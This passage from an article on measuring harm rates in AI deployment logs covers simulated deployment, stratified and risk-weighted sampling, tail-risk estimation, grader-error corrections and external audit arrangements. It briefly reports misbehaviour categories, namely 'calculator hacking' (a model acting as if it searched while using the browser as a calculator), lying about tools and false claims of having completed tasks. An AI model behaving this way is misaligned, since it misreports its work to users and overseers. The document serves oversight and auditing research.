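Repeating the previous model's production rates predicted the new model's rates about as well as random openings did. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including some that the selected prompts did not cover, such as lying about tools, random openings did better in 11 but had a slightly worse average score. The result did not support the researchers' main hypothesis that simulation would beat this simple forecast. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which made a forecast of no change hard to beat. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, random openings did better in eight.

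The previous model's rate also comes from a random sample of real traffic, so its success does not support choosing prompts by judgment. Measured by ratio, the converted scores were closer to the true rate than GPT-5.2's old rate in only four of the nine categories, and only slightly closer in those. For violence, they gave 12.1, compared with the old rate of 11.4. In the other five categories they were further off, sometimes by a very large factor. Anyone who already had a random sample of the last model's traffic would have gained little by adding the selected scores.

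### Errors that random selection leaves in

The worst forecast from random openings was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's old rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer estimate.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to random conversation openings from its own traffic and compared the results with what it had done in production. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. This difference explained most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a software mismatch with the production system, which they have since fixed. Web browsing is also hard to recreate. They estimate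 that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In April, OpenAI still called the simulation experimental and acknowledged that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. An auditor who reads stored transcripts avoids the error that comes from generating the answers again, but mistakes by the grader can affect both kinds of study.

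Calculator hacking also shows an advantage of random openings. The behaviour was new in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have revealed it before release. Prompts built from past failures are unlikely to test for a failure that no earlier model had. OpenAI lists this as a selection bias of traditional tests, which people usually build with particular kinds of misbehaviour in mind.

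### A random sample from the wrong population

Outside researchers cannot randomly sample conversations from OpenAI's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Each new model wrote its own final reply to each conversation, and the team again used the share of bad replies directly as its forecast.

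These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from openings in recent traffic. The raw scores on selected prompts were wrong by factors of 60 to 1,200. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is only moderately better than guessing, but the prompts were two to three years old and the rates needed no conversion.

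The forecasts were least reliable for behaviour connected with AI agents. Sheahan and Carroll, who ran a similar analysis with two additional models, report errors about 37 times larger in six such categories, including invented facts and false claims of having completed a task. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, so a few extreme cases may have produced it. They also found much larger errors in these categories when they used a measure that allows for chance variation in rare events.

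WildChat has few conversations of the relevant kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

Sampling from the wrong population and choosing by judgment can both give a wrong rate, but in different ways. The error from a random sample of WildChat depends on how WildChat differs from current traffic. Researchers can study part of that difference without knowing which replies are harmful, for example by comparing conversation length or tool use.

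Suppose that in both an old log and a new one, 0.5% of agent sessions and 0.02% of ordinary chats contain some harm. Agent sessions make up 1% of the old log and 20% of the new one. A random sample of the old log would give a harm rate of about 0.025%, but the rate in the new log is 0.116%. If the researchers know the new mix, they can reweight the old sample so that agent sessions count for 20% of it, and it then gives 0.116% on average.

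Suppose an auditor has the new log but chooses transcripts by judgment, and is 20 times as likely to pick a harmful one as a harmless one of the same type. About 9% of the chosen agent sessions and 0.4% of the chosen chats will be harmful. As before, weighting the two types by their correct shares does not remove the effect of this preference, so the estimate is 2.1%, about 18 times the true rate.

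Weighting an old log works only if it contains every important type of conversation and harm is equally common within each type in both logs. WildChat may not meet either condition. Its users knew that others would read their conversations and may have avoided sensitive matters, and weighting cannot add agent sessions that use tools that did not exist in 2024.

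## Random designs that over-sample likely harm

An auditor can heavily over-sample flagged transcripts and still get an unbiased estimate of the harm rate if a computer draws the transcripts at random within each cell and the estimate weights each cell by its share of the log. The quotas then affect only the estimate's precision, and well-chosen quotas make it more precise than an estimate from a simple random sample of the same size.

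### Dividing 2,000 transcripts between the cells

When transcripts are drawn at random, the standard error given earlier for post-stratified estimates covers all the sampling error. The table shows this standard error for four ways of reading 2,000 transcripts from the example log, where the true rate is 0.399%.

| Design | Flagged transcripts read | Unflagged transcripts read | Standard error, in percentage points |
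|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 1,980 | 0.141 |
| Stratified, in the log's proportions | 20 | 1,980 | 0.124 |
| Stratified, equal split | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 |
| Stratified, best split | 255 | 1,745 | 0.080 |

Statisticians call the best split Neyman allocation. The number of transcripts to read from each cell is proportional to

*N*ⱼ × √(*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)),

which is the cell's size multiplied by the standard deviation of harm within it. For the flagged cell this is 10,000 × 0.458, or about 4,580, and for the unflagged cell it is 990,000 × 0.0316, or about 31,290. The flagged cell therefore gets about 13% of the 2,000 places.

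Because 30% of flagged transcripts are harmful, their outcomes vary a lot, so the auditor reads one in 39 of them, compared with one in 567 unflagged transcripts. But there are 99 times as many unflagged transcripts, so an error in their estimated harm rate affects the total 99 times as much as an equal error in the rate for flagged ones. With the equal split, unflagged transcripts account for 98% of the estimate's variance, so reading still more flagged transcripts would barely reduce it.

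To calculate this split, the auditor has to guess the rate in each cell, perhaps from an earlier audit. If the guess is bad, the estimate is still right on average and only a little less precise. For example, if the auditor assumed a miss rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the true one, the formula would allocate 633 places to flagged transcripts and 1,367 to unflagged ones, and the standard error would be 0.087 points instead of 0.080.

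However, the standard error is a poor guide to the margin of error because the 1,745 unflagged transcripts contain fewer than two harmful ones on average. If the auditor finds two, the usual symmetrical 95% interval for the miss rate runs from −0.04% to 0.27%, even though a rate cannot be negative. In about one sample in six, none of the unflagged transcripts are harmful. The usual formula then treats the miss rate as exactly zero, and the interval for the whole log runs from about 0.25% to 0.36%, which excludes the true rate.

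An exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution directly. It excludes only the rates at which a count at least as high as the one observed, or at least as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance. For two cases in 1,745, it runs from 0.014% to 0.41%. An auditor can combine the cells cautiously by calculating a 97.5% exact interval for each, weighting the limits by the cells' sizes and adding them. If the auditor also found 77 harmful transcripts among the 255 flagged ones, the estimated harm rate would be 0.42%, with a range of about 0.25% to 0.83%.

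### Pinterest's risk scores

A company with a risk score for every item can let the chance of selection rise smoothly with the score instead of dividing items into two cells. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest has done this daily for over a year. It typically draws 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area and uses a language model to label the ones that break the rules.

Each item gets a weight

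*w* = *C*^*ν* × (*s*^*γ* + *ε*),

where *C* is its number of views that day and *s* is a risk score from the models that help Pinterest enforce its rules. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and risk affect selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk. The small constant *ε* is a floor that gives every item some chance of selection, however low its score. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

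The chance that any one draw picks an item, *p*, is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The estimated share of views that went to violating content is

sum of (violating views / *p*) / sum of (views / *p*),

with both sums taken over the sampled items. Suppose two images each had 1,000 views, and their risk scores are 0.8 and 0.1. A draw is about eight times as likely to pick the first image, but dividing by *p* makes each pick count an eighth as much. The risk score therefore affects which items the language model examines but does not tilt the estimate. This is the principle behind Horvitz-Thompson weights, adapted to repeated draws.

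In three policy areas, samples drawn using risk scores had 6 to 11 times the share of violating items found in samples drawn by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated severely degraded scores. The confidence interval became 63% wider, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. When Pinterest updates its scoring model, it runs the old and new scores side by side to check that the estimates agree.

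Favouring risky items too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In the simulations, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. With *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violating, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with *γ* = 1. A few sampled items had very little chance of selection, so their weights were large enough to dominate every estimate. The 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of only about 100.

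The same thing can happen in the example log. Suppose the risk scores are perfectly accurate probabilities, 0.3 for every flagged transcript and 0.001 for every unflagged one. Drawing in proportion to the scores would give about 1,500 flagged transcripts and 500 unflagged ones, with a standard error of 0.141 points, no better than a simple random sample. Drawing in proportion to their square roots would give about 300 flagged and 1,700 unflagged, which is close to the best split. Pinterest's simulated scores were much less extreme, averaging 0.8 for violating items and 0.2 for the rest, so a *γ* of 1 worked well there.

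### Sampling in two phases

When nobody has flagged or scored the log, and running a language model over a million transcripts would cost too much, the auditor can sample in two phases. A computer first draws a large random sample, and a cheap scanner sorts those transcripts into cells. The computer then draws a smaller random sample from each cell for careful reading. A transcript's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the first sample multiplied by its chance of then entering the second.

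Suppose the first phase draws 100,000 transcripts from the example log, and the scanner's flags match the company's, marking about 1,000 of them. The auditor then reads 255 flagged and 1,745 unflagged transcripts. Each flagged one has an inclusion probability of 0.1 × 0.255 = 0.0255 and counts for about 39 transcripts, while each unflagged one counts for about 567. The standard error is 0.081 points, compared with 0.080 for scanning the whole log, so scanning only a tenth of the log loses almost no precision.

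Lawyers use a related check when a lawsuit obliges one side to hand over its relevant documents. Software sorts the documents, and the lawyers read a random sample of those it discards. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that turn out to be relevant, and it corresponds to the miss rate in a transcript audit.

A low elusion rate can be misleading when harmful transcripts are rare. In the example log the rate is only 0.1%, yet the flags missed a quarter of the harmful transcripts. Auditors should therefore multiply the rate by the number of discarded transcripts to estimate how many harmful ones the flags missed, and compare that with the number found among the flagged transcripts.

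### Harms too rare to sample directly

If a harm occurred in one transcript in a million and the flags did not pick it out, auditors would probably find no cases of it, even with the best split. Researchers have developed ways to estimate how often such rare behaviour occurs by testing the model itself instead of reading stored transcripts.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. A language model's replies are partly random, so the same prompt can produce thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. When the researchers took the single most likely reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%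 of them.

To avoid sampling so many replies, the researchers make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations. They sample answers from that version and multiply each harmful one by

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. Each appearance counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. If the answer appears 50 times in 500 samples from the unsafe version, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. It also needs something like Pinterest's floor, because the unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original can. Mixing the two models' word probabilities is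 one way to ensure this.

These probabilities apply to individual prompts and can change greatly with the wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about one in a million to 19%. To turn such figures into a harm rate, a company would have to average them over a random sample of real prompts. Angell and colleagues used fixed sets of prompts and left testing on a realistic distribution of prompts to future work. Their method also requires access to the model's weights.

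In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a large one. They estimate each prompt's probability of producing the behaviour and measure how the highest probability, *p*, grows with the number of prompts. In their data, −ln *p* tends to fall by a constant proportion each time the number of prompts rises tenfold.

For example, if the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of one in a million and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, so the worst of them should have a probability of about 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within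 a factor of ten of the true value.

That accuracy depends on drawing the small set from the same distribution as the large one. A set of prompts that testers picked for difficulty would violate this assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) invent a distribution of prompts instead of using real ones. Their program turns random numbers into strings of text, then searches in stages for strings that produce increasingly extreme behaviour, such as extremely long answers. If a tenth of the strings at each of four stages pass, the probability of passing all four is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The method can compare models on equal terms, but Eshra and colleagues warn that its probabilities are not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment.

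### When the grader makes mistakes

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a grader that makes no mistakes. Random selection cannot correct a grader's errors. If *t* is the grader's sensitivity, the share of harmful transcripts that it marks, and *f* is its false positive rate, the share of harmless ones that it wrongly marks, then

measured rate = *t* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate).

A grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5% would measure the example log's rate as 0.9 × 0.399% + 0.005 × 99.601%, or 0.86%, more than twice the true rate. False positives cause all of this excess. The grader would mark about 8,570 transcripts in the full log as harmful, and 4,980 of them would be harmless. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their language model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives, while keeping its sensitivity above a set level.

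Missed cases also raise the upper limit given by the rule of three. If a random sample contains no marked transcripts, the limit is about 3/(*n* × *t*) instead of 3/*n*. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculated how many transcripts it would take to show that fewer than 5% contain a flaw in the test. Consistent with the formula, they needed about 75 if human readers caught 80% of flaws and about 120 if an automated scanner caught half.

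In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening that is the same as the formula given earlier for a classifier's marks. It subtracts *f* from the measured rate and divides the result by *t* − *f*. In the example, this gives (0.857% − 0.5%) / 0.895, or 0.399%.

The correction works only if *t* and *f* are accurate for the transcripts in the log. Suppose the auditor measures them on a validation set filled with hard cases, such as crime novels and medical questions that look harmful but are not. The grader might mark 2% of those harmless transcripts as harmful, four times its false positive rate in the log. The corrected harm rate would then be (0.857% − 2%) / 0.88, or −1.3%.

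Negative rates have occurred in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommended items that were not in a catalogue, using another language model as the judge. For the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's error rates was estimated from only three human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

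Chance errors in *f* matter even when the validation set is random. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers, using a false positive rate estimated from three mistakes in 94 pairs. That estimate may be accurate enough for a common outcome, but it would be useless for a harm found in 0.4% of transcripts. The calibration set also contained no pairs of two human comments, and the paper acknowledges that the error rates were not tested on such pairs.

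A grader's error rates can also differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined judges that marked two models' answers to test questions. On biology questions, one judge's *t* − *f* was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. When Fiedler used the same error rates for both models, the corrected results could indicate with high confidence that the wrong model was better. A company that measures its grader's error rates on last year's transcripts could make the same mistake when it compares last year's harm rate with this year's.

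If the auditor knows only rough limits on the error rates, the correction can still give a range. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate between 0.3% and 0.7%, a measured rate of 0.857% is consistent with true rates from about 0.18% to 0.62%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into a statistical model that also uses human labels. This reduced the variance but added a small bias, and it helped most when there were few human labels.

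Pinterest takes its validation items from the same weighted random draw as the rest of its sample, so if the language model makes more mistakes on risky or popular content, the validation results reflect this in the right proportions. The company normally shows the uncorrected rate on its internal dashboards and applies the correction when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, the auditor's grader would need correcting, because its false positive rate is more than half the rate it measures.

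### Combining machine and human labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, corrects a grader without estimating *t* and *f* separately. A machine labels the whole log, and people label a random sample of it. The difference between the two sets of labels in the sample shows the machine's average error, and

estimated harm rate = share marked by the machine in the log − average of (machine label − human label) in the sample.

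For example, the machine marks 0.857% of the log. In a random sample of 2,000 transcripts, it marks 17, while people find that eight are harmful. The difference is 9/2,000, or 0.45 percentage points, and subtracting it from 0.857% gives an estimate of 0.407%. Even if the machine is inaccurate or biased, the estimate is right on average as long as the human labels are correct and the sample is random. Kalton uses a random sample to correct a model by the same logic.

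A machine that makes many false positives can still make the result less precise than the human labels alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore limits how much the machine affects the result:

estimated harm rate = human share + *λ* × (machine's share in the log − machine's share in the sample).

Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the machine's labels, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best value, about 0.42 in the example, depends on how closely the machine's labels follow the human ones. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods and proved that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction, and that for yes-or-no outcomes PPI++ with the best *λ* is as precise as any such method can be.

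The table applies their formulas to the example log. It assumes that the machine has labelled every transcript, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and that people label 2,000 of them. The last row instead uses the machine's labels to define the strata for a stratified random sample.

| How the auditor uses the labels | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2,000 random human labels alone | 0.141 |
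| Rogan-Gladen, with *t* and *f* from those labels | 0.182 |
| PPI | 0.164 |
| PPI++ with the best *λ* | 0.111 |
| Human labels for 351 marked and 1,649 unmarked transcripts, drawn at random | 0.054 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction and ordinary PPI do worse than using human labels alone, because the machine's false positives outnumber the harmful transcripts. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that using a machine judge with correction improves most on human labels alone when the true rate is near 50%. On their main benchmark, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough to beat human labels alone.

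Using the machine's marks to decide which transcripts people read cuts the standard error to about half that of PPI++. But the 1,649 unmarked transcripts they read would include fewer than one harmful transcript on average, and about half of such samples would include none. When a sample includes none, up to 0.18% of all unmarked transcripts could still be harmful, by the rule of three. An auditor who uses this design should report an exact interval, which will be much wider than one computed from the standard error.

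Lee and colleagues point out that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the human-labelled set has a different share of harmful items from the log, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both. PPI does not work when the shares differ. If half the human-labelled transcripts were harmful, the grader would mark 45.25% of them as harmful, which is 4.75 points too low. PPI would add that difference to the 0.857% the grader marked in the log and estimate a harm rate of 5.6%. Over-sampling hard cases in the labelled set can bias both methods, because it also changes the grader's error rates.

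Auditors can also collect human labels for a random sample in stages. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes confidence intervals that remain valid however often the auditor checks them, so the auditor can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough. In a test on news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels for an interval ten percentage points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative. But 55% of those headlines were misinformation, and an interval that wide would be of little use for estimating a harm rate below 1%.

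### What an outside auditor needs

A company can use any of these designs on its own log. An outside auditor needs the company's help to do so, and a folder of transcripts that the company has selected is not enough, because it is another hand-picked sample.

The simplest arrangement is for the company to give the auditor a complete list of transcript numbers for the product and period, along with each transcript's cell or risk score. The auditor can then draw the sample and ask for those transcripts. The list need not contain any conversation text, and the auditor could read the sampled transcripts on the company's computers to protect users' privacy.

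If the company will not share the list, the auditor can witness the draw. The company first fixes the list and gives the auditor a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. The auditor then supplies a number to start the random-number generator, and an agreed program makes the draw. The company cannot arrange the list to suit the number because it fixed the list before learning the number. The auditor can later check the hash and repeat the draw, perhaps under supervision.

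The auditor also needs the number of transcripts in each cell to weight the results. Without weighting, the best split would give a share of about 3.9% instead of 0.399%. When risk scores determine the draw, the company has to supply each sampled transcript's draw probability. It should record these probabilities when it draws the sample, because later versions of the scoring model may give different scores. Pinterest saves the sampled items with their weights and the versions of the policy, instructions and language model that produced each label.

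The company must then hand over every transcript that the computer selected. Suppose it withholds 40 of a simple random sample of 2,000 for legal reasons, and the auditor finds eight harmful transcripts among the other 1,960. The harmful share of the full sample could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of the missing transcripts is harmful, to 2.4%, if all of them are. Replacing the 40 with other transcripts would hide this uncertainty, just as a quota interviewer hides a refusal by interviewing a neighbour instead.

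Finally, the auditor needs to know what the company left out of the list and how much. Williams and colleagues list the kinds of traffic they excluded from their ChatGPT figures. An auditor would also want the number of transcripts in each excluded group, including those that users deleted or the company never stored. The auditor could compare the total with billing records or server counts, which would reveal a large undisclosed gap in the list.
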